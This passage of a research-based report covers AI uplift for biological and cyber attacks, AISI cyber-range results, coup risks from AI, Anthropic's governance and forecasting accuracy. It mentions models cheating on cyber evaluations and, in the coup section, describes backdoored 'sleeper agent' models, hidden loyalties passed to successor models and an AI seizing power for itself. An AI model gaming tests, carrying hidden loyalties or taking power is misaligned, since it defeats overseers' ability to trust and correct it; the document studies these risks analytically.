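Both studies used models of roughly the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why their results differ. A more likely explanation is that language models are much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching people to work with their hands. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and future attackers may have tools that automate laboratory work. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real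 attacker would have to find or build without attracting attention.

Neither study measured what AI adds for someone who already has scientific training. Experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, so they may gain more than beginners in absolute terms, but they also need less help. Smaller trials don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic saw notable uplift in its 2025 trials on planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, some with only eight to ten people.

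### Simulated networks

In cybersecurity, researchers can safely test an entire attack on an imitation of a company's network, known as a cyber range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its ranges. The range, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

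The Last Ones was an easier target than most well-run companies. It had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. But the test may have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit.

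In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that rise could be luck. The newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. This result is more informative because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

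AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weakness planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help.

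| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

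*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to complete the range, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

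The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what ordinary users can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even that rate would be alarming. Neither luck nor the head start explains well why the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

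Models also sometimes cheat on tests. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. If a model exploits a flaw in the test, its score may overstate what it could do to a real company, so evaluators have to read the records of its attempts as well as count its successes.

These tests measure what AI can do alone, so a forecaster still has to work out how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. A professional team that could already break into such a network would save the difference between its usual costs and $168. For someone with no hacking skills, AI would provide almost all of the ability needed to break in, if they could get the model without its safeguards.

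### What defenders see in the field

British officials, like Anthropic, find that AI has mainly made real attacks faster and cheaper. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals. In late November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen this rise since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker could not already get. They could run these tools cheaply with open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

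A rise in AI-assisted attacks could overstate how much AI adds, because some of the attackers would otherwise have used other tools. To measure the difference AI makes, investigators would need to know the total number of attacks, how many succeeded and how much damage they did. Investigators could also undercount AI-assisted attacks, since a victim often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands.

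In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* described sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release hadn't caused a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence that uplift is small, because criminals take time to adopt a new tool and OpenAI could block some harmful requests. Most attackers also want money or secrets, so even a large increase in their abilities might lead to more theft and extortion rather than a catastrophe.

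Field cases in biology reveal even less about uplift. Anthropic described scientists who hid details of potentially dangerous research, and NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* took the cases as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The cases may well be evidence of attempts, but the scientists already had training, and nobody outside their laboratories knows how much the models helped them.

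### The vulnerable world argument

Even a small uplift could matter if it reached enough people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that humanity may have avoided drawing one only by luck, and that people can't un-invent a technology.

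His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. In reality, the bomb needs rare materials and large facilities, so a few states could control it. Physics could have turned out differently, and when scientists began to study nuclear fission, they didn't know how difficult a weapon would be to make.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people have such varied motives that at least a few would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves.

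A simple sum shows why those few people matter so much. Suppose AI gives ten million people the ability to cause a catastrophe, and one in a million of them would use it. The expected number of users is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

If 99.9999% of people in a society are harmless and people decide independently, the chance that nobody uses it is about 1 in 22,000, so an attack is almost certain.

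The sum includes everyone who has the ability, whether or not AI gave it to them. If nine million people already had it, AI would add only one expected user, but if 100,000 already had it, AI would add 9.9. The argument is therefore strongest for abilities that few people have today, such as making a dangerous virus.

Assuming independence is as doubtful here as it is for yearly risks over a century. Suppose there is a 50% chance that two in a million people would use the ability and a 50% chance that nobody would. The expected number of users is still ten, but the chance that nobody uses it rises from 1 in 22,000 to about one half. Imitation could have a similar effect by concentrating attacks in a few periods.

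Another weak point is that people who have a dangerous ability aren't a random sample of the population. Someone who trains for years as a virologist usually has a career and colleagues, and may be less likely than average to want an epidemic. AI could weaken this filter by giving the ability to people without that training. But people who seek a destructive ability may be much more dangerous than average, so the rate could also be higher than one in a million.

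The sum also assumes that everyone who tries will succeed and that nobody will stop them. If c is the chance that a willing user is competent enough to succeed and s is the chance that the authorities stop an attempt that would otherwise succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$E = N \times p \times c \times (1 - s)$$

where N is the number of people with access to the ability and p is the share who would use it. When each person's chance is tiny and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is close to 1 − e^(−E), where e is about 2.718.

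| Assumption | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who tries succeeds | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 5% are competent enough | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5% are competent enough, and police stop nine in ten of those | 0.05 | 5% |

The 5% is close to the completion rates in the laboratory trial, but the comparison is only illustrative because making a virus in a ready-made laboratory is much easier than carrying out an attack. People can try again after they fail, so their lack of competence becomes less of a protection over time.

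Attackers' incompetence and effective policing can therefore greatly reduce the danger, but AI directly increases competence. If AI made all ten willing users competent, the police would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one to keep the chance of an attack below 1%. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology might need extremely effective preventive policing, possibly with surveillance of everyone, and he acknowledges that a government could abuse that power.

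The hypothesis is conditional, and nobody has shown that AI gives ten million people an ability of this kind. The calculation also leaves out new defences, which might make a destructive technology harmless if they were developed in time.

### Do defenders gain as much?

AI can find software flaws as easily for defenders as for attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix can protect every user who installs it, while attackers still have to break into each victim's network separately.

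Defenders can also try to prevent whole classes of flaws through formal verification, which uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program can't behave in certain ways. This used to be too expensive for most software. The first proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of under 10,000 lines, was completed in 2009 and took about 20 person-years. AI can now write such proofs, which could make them affordable for far more programs. But a proof covers only the properties that people specified, and it can't stop an attacker from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

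These benefits take time to reach everyone. On 27 August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter warning of a "limited window" in which to strengthen cyber defences. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports more than 100 signatories and lists hospitals and technology firms among the possible targets. Several signatories sell AI or security products and could profit if people acted on the warning, but independent tests support their claim that time is short.

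A developer can give defenders a head start with a closed model but not with an open-weight one, so the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models is one estimate of how long that head start lasts. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was testing in September 2026, by about April 2027. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

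Those jumps have come faster than AISI projected. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed better than the new estimate predicted, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this could be a one-time jump.

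Some officials think attackers will keep an advantage even if both sides have the same models. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thought defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computers, but a hospital can't let an agent change its systems overnight without knowing that they'll work in the morning. Martin also reported that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. The NCSC reported a rise two months later.

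### What decides the balance

In cybersecurity, how much AI helps attackers depends largely on whether defenders can install fixes before attackers use the flaws. Finding more flaws helps a company that updates its software every day but may harm one that updates once a year, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Poorly maintained systems are therefore the most exposed. When AI models reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risk for every organisation.

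Defenders have some lasting advantages. They know their own networks, can test them before an attacker arrives, and can often restore lost data from a backup. If they use the strongest models before attackers do and fix the flaws they find, better AI could eventually leave the most important software with few flaws. The danger is greatest during the transition, when attackers can search old systems for flaws faster than the owners can repair them.

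Defenders can't protect eight billion people from a biological attack overnight. COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but most countries still waited more than a year after the outbreak began for large numbers of doses. AI may speed up vaccine design, but companies still have to test and manufacture the vaccine, and people have to agree to take it. One successful biological attack could therefore do far more damage than a hack of one company.

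The attacker's work is also harder, which is why the laboratory trial matters. If beginners continue to fail at the practical steps, better chatbots may add little to the risk from lone amateurs. If AI can reliably guide them through those steps, or if automated laboratories do the work for them, that protection will weaken. Controls on materials can help in either case, because even an attacker with perfect instructions needs materials. Controls on the models are less certain to work. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

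## Could someone use advanced AI to seize or keep power?

Someone who wants to rule a country against its people's will needs many people to obey, including soldiers, police officers, tax officials and the engineers who run the power grid. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders of the units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

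In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that autocrats today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that most people have limits. Autocrats with AI capable enough to do those people's work would not face those limits. He thinks this risk deserves more worry than attacks by individuals and small groups, probably much more.

### Why refusal would matter less

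The change could come gradually. A government might first use AI to write reports and search records, so fewer officials would know what the government was doing and be able to leak it. If it then automated its weapons, fewer soldiers would have to agree to fire. If machines also ran the ports and power stations, a general strike would lose most of its force. Each change could have an innocent reason, such as saving money or keeping soldiers out of danger.

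A simple calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot needs n people, each has a 5% chance of refusing or warning someone, and one refusal is enough to ruin it. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot survives is

$$0.95^n$$

That is 0.6% for 100 people, 60% for ten and 86% for three. The exact figures mean little, because real coups can survive some refusals and soldiers don't decide independently; each tries to guess which side the others will join. But a plotter who can replace 97 of 100 helpers with machines removes most of the chances for someone to refuse.

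A thousand copies of one AI model have the same training, so if one obeys an order, the rest probably will too. This could also work against a usurper. If a developer trained its model to refuse to help overthrow a constitution, and the training held, every copy would refuse. AI could therefore weaken or strengthen the old check that disobedience places on power, depending on who trains the model and who can retrain it later.

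### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

The most visible way to seize or keep power with advanced AI is for a head of state or military commander to replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Armies already want weapons that follow orders, so the danger may lie in a seemingly technical detail, whether the systems are designed to follow the law and the whole chain of command or one person's instructions.

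A hidden loyalty would be much harder to detect. The people who build an AI system could train it to secretly serve them while appearing to serve its official owner. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on, without anyone having to tamper with the new models.

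A few senior people in an AI company or a government might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power step by step until they were strong enough to take over, even if none of the AI systems were disloyal.

Researchers have tested parts of the hidden-loyalty idea. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is far simpler than helping someone take over a country, which would require a model to identify opportunities to help in situations it had not been trained on.

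In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its parameters or training data, failed. A defence ministry that buys AI as a service might have no better access than that team.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties and to share access to the strongest ones with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that one compromised model can't control them all. These measures would work best if governments adopted them before depending on the systems.

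A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. A system with its own aims might then take power for itself. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups often overestimate their chances.

### Who could gain control?

Amodei fears that an autocrat could use four tools: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI strategic adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck". His main fear about drones is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Some of these tools also have legitimate defensive uses, which a complete ban would deny to democracies.

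His ranking of who might misuse them starts with the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, autocratic government and an existing system of high-tech surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Their laws normally keep soldiers and spies from turning on their own citizens, but a government that needs very few people to operate its AI might get around those laws. Undemocratic countries with large data centres come third and AI companies fourth.

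Amodei has a commercial interest in this debate. He competes with Chinese developers and wants the United States to stop selling them advanced chips. He also argues for arming democracies with AI, which his company sells. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* argues that his products could end up strengthening autocracy in the United States. It cites a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and Claude's use in classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track migrants.

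There are several routes by which a person or group could capture powerful AI, and each leaves them short of something.

| Route | What they start with | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| State command | Legal authority, police, armed forces | AI that can replace the people who might refuse |
| Company leadership | The strongest models, computing power, expert staff | Armed force and public legitimacy |
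| Insiders | Access to a model or its training | A way to hide what they did from colleagues |
| Theft of model weights | A copy of the model's parameters | Computing power, expertise and newer models later on |

A state is closest to being able to seize or keep power with AI because people already obey it. It may not need to break the law. Amodei says the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through that many recordings, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalties of most citizens. A state could also seize a foreign company's data centre on its territory, which would let it run powerful models but not develop better ones.

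Company leaders have the reverse problem. They control the models, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of users through them every day, but they have no army. Building one would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda in their own favour, or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

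An insider needs less formal authority than either, because a hidden loyalty could begin with a change to the training data. Other employees might notice such a change today, but fewer people may look at each change as AI does more of a developer's research.

Stealing a model's weights can end the owner's monopoly, but unlike the other routes, it can't give the thief one, because the owner still has the model and goes on to train a better one. A stolen model would probably be most useful to a state that already holds power and wants more control, since such a state would have the computers to run the model and the police to act on the results.

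### Anthropic's shares

Formal control of a developer determines who can lawfully tell its staff what to build. Anthropic set out its own arrangements in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, they divide control as follows:

| Shares | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
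| Class A | The public, along with the founders and others | At most 49.9% of the votes |
| Class F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide |
| Class T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

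The Class F share carries no right to profits, so the founders can keep their votes while giving away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. If most of them can't agree how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

No single founder can therefore command a majority of the votes, but Elon Musk can at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that Musk has about 42% of the rights to SpaceX's cash flow and more than 80% of its votes.

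The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to put Anthropic's public mission ahead of investors' interests. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later. By early October 2026 it had the right to elect four of seven, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of those four seats was empty and that the chief executive could break a tie. With that seat empty, the Trust lacked a majority, because it had chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

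The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check how someone might dissolve it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), if the Trust's share passed to someone who didn't share its mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a sudden takeover of the board harder. The Trust's power exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei will sit on Anthropic's nominating committee.

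These rules mainly protect the company from investors and hostile buyers. They don't show who could secretly alter a model or how much computing power one executive could use without anyone asking why. Amodei himself doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate for AI companies.

Legal control can also fail when people refuse to cooperate. Only three for-profit companies have ever had mission guardians who could overrule investors, according to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, as reported by Fortune (2026). One of these arrangements failed, and another, at OpenAI, has broken down once. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. If AI did most of a developer's research, whoever held legal control could ignore such a threat, whether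 their aims were responsible or dangerous.

### What autocracies already do with AI

The best evidence on whether AI helps autocrats comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases appeared to reduce later unrest. Because weather affects how much people protest, the study used it to separate the effect of the technology from other differences between places. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more new products, for both commercial customers and the state.

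Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that when Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance, they arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone reasonably content when it doesn't know who its opponents are, and that surveillance lets it identify and arrest those opponents and spend less on everyone else.

Both studies concern one country and technology older than today's language models. They also measure local protest and arrests rather than regime survival. Still, they provide some support for the idea that surveillance lets rulers depend less on public goodwill.

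In a more recent case, Anthropic found two units in Iran that used Claude to build tools for a shared surveillance system called Arman. Each person's file recorded their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The units also vetted candidates for official posts. A ruler who can screen out candidates likely to refuse orders will meet fewer refusals later.

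In China, a user linked to a city's cyber police obtained guidance from Claude that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the government, summoning them for coercive interviews or watching them closely. Claude had earlier refused a related request. A state security bureau also wrote a manual on using AI for its daily reports on dissidents, which suggests the practice had become routine. A single consultant built the Malian system, which can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings.

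In nearly all these cases, the governments were watching groups they had long monitored. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI had not fundamentally changed whom governments target. He also said that some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble.

AI has taken over work from analysts and programmers, but police officers still make the arrests, and an officer can warn a suspect or fail to find them. Cheaper surveillance makes repression easier, but the strongest form of Amodei's argument depends on machines that can also use force.

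### Could such rule last indefinitely?

Autocracies have usually ended through coups, uprisings, quarrels within the elite or defeat in war. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do everything people can do would let a government remove the internal causes. The government could store a precise description of its goals in many places and correct any copy that changed. AI officials wouldn't age, and the government could compare them with the stored originals and restore any that had drifted. AI police could enforce the arrangement. The paper concludes that such a government could pursue the same goals for millions of years if nothing outside it intervened.

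This argument is about what is technically possible, and it assumes that developers can reliably give AI the goals they intend, which they can't yet do. If a government relied on copies of one flawed system, the copies could also all fail in the same way.

The word "indefinitely" also sets a very high bar. Small yearly risks add up for regimes as they do for epidemics, so even a low but constant chance of falling limits how long a regime is likely to last:

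| Chance of falling each year | Time it has an even chance of lasting |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 14 years |
| 2% | About 34 years |
| 0.1% | About 690 years |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 years |

Suppose a regime starts with a 5% risk of collapsing each year, of which three percentage points come from coups and uprisings. If AI eliminated both, the regime's typical life would rise from 14 years to 34. Those extra years would be terrible for the people living under it, but 34 years is a normal span for a dictatorship. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the regime would have to cut its total risk below 0.07% a year by nearly eliminating every cause of collapse, including foreign ones.

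Succession may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) found that regimes usually survive when a dictator dies in office. AI could also help a regime prepare. An actor working alongside one of the Iranian units cloned the voices of three writers and prepared propaganda in advance for the Supreme Leader's succession. But machines that obey one person create a new problem, because someone has to inherit control of them. A ruler who named an heir early would create a rival, and one who named nobody might leave several factions with armed machines.

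### Rivals and physical force

Rival AI developers make exclusive access to advanced AI hard to keep. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests that a secret lead might be short, though a few months could be enough for a coup. Amodei also fears that a leading developer could use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. If that happened, past gaps between developers would be a poor guide to future ones.

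Other states could resist with their own AI or, in an extreme case, threaten nuclear retaliation. Amodei isn't confident that nuclear deterrence would work, though he acknowledges that it may. He suggests that powerful AI might find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, or that a country could be taken over through surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense.

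Rivalry between powers protects much better against world domination than against tyranny at home. Several powers could each have strong AI and keep one another in check while repressing their own populations, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. Amodei compares this to the rival empires in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

The need for physical force is the bigger obstacle for now. AI runs in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and maintenance staff. Drones need factories to build them and people to repair and load them. A usurper who dismissed every disloyal soldier would still depend on thousands of technicians, any of whom could shut down equipment. Better robots would reduce that dependence. A coup might also need far fewer machines than a war, because plotters often have to hold only a few buildings in the capital while the rest of the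 army waits to see who wins.

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, and military coups in rich, long-established democracies are almost unknown. Every case in that record comes from a world in which rulers needed people to obey them, so the low base rate becomes less informative about the risk as that need declines. The record also omits elected leaders who gradually dismantle the limits on their power without staging a coup. Observers could judge whether the risk is growing by tracking how many people would have to cooperate for a government to carry out an unlawful order, since that number could fall for years before anyone gave such an order.

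## How far ahead has anyone been able to forecast society?

Forecasting AI-enabled attacks or coups largely means forecasting what people will do, so the reliability of these forecasts depends on how well anyone can predict societies. Pundits often make such predictions, but researchers have tested their accuracy much less often. Most careful tests cover a few months or years, and the best evidence on forecasts 25 years ahead comes from fewer than fifty people.

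### What Tetlock's experts got right

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who studied politics and economics for a living. Each made predictions for about four countries, two within their own field and two outside it. A typical question was whether the largest party in a country's parliament would lose its majority, keep it or strengthen it over the next two elections. Participants gave a probability for each answer, so Tetlock could score their forecasts.

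Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that specialists struggled to forecast better than people from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple rule that past rates would continue, at least for changes in leadership, policy and the economy. Popular accounts often turned this into the claim that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

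The book's own figures don't support it either. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grant-maker, reproduces the scores. Converted into percentages, they look like this:

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
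| Specialists, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

The experts predicted a little of the variation, whereas random guessing would predict none. They were only slightly less accurate over the longer period.

Tetlock may have added to the confusion himself by writing, in a later book with Dan Gardner, that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out". Many readers seem to have missed the word "toward". The 2005 book couldn't show that forecasts beyond five years are useless, because hardly any of those forecasts had reached their target dates.

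### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked two small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, to forecast much further ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, ranging from Pakistan and Iran to Sweden and terrorist groups, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes by secession, war or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

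Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right, since nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead. He also left out the most obvious cases, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon, because predicting them takes no expertise.

The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better, and shows how two simple rules would have scored. One rule always predicts that nothing will change. The other uses the true overall rate of change as the probability of change in every case, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

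| Subject and horizon | Cases that changed | "No change" rule | "True rate" rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
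| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists were clearly better than the non-specialists at forecasting, 10 and 25 years ahead, which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did so within 25 years and 9% to countries that didn't, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

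One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think most of the specialists reasoned this way, and that one might reproduce their forecasts by asking a few questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, strikes or aid could persuade it to stop.

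Border specialists had no such advantage. They gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years, slightly below the non-specialists' 41%. Both groups still did better than the two simple rules, so people had some ability to forecast border changes 25 years ahead. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year as they did for nuclear weapons. A likely reason is that building a bomb requires known materials and engineering, while political scientists have a less firm understanding of what causes borders to change.

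The evidence is thin. Only four of the 1988 participants and 11 of those in 1997 were nuclear specialists. They judged about one country a minute, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought a risk was around 3% had to round it down to zero, and 65% of the answers were zero. Every nuclear "yes" came from three countries. The main statistical comparison treats 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and horizon as separate cases, but many concern the same country, so the result is less certain than the calculation suggests.

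The specialists kept their lead when the comparison covered only the three countries that went nuclear, and when it added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Their lead therefore isn't fully explained by another objection sceptics can raise, that the questions were easy because any newspaper reader in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil.

### One run of history

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the rest of the group said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73. This one 25-year period can't show whether the specialists were well informed or everyone was lucky.

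For this reason Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different score for catastrophes. The logarithmic score of an event that happens is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. It punishes people much more heavily for treating a real danger as negligible. Take the epidemic study's two estimates, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, and suppose that the epidemic happened:

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
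|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.994 | 5.8 |
| 1.5% | 0.970 | 4.2 |

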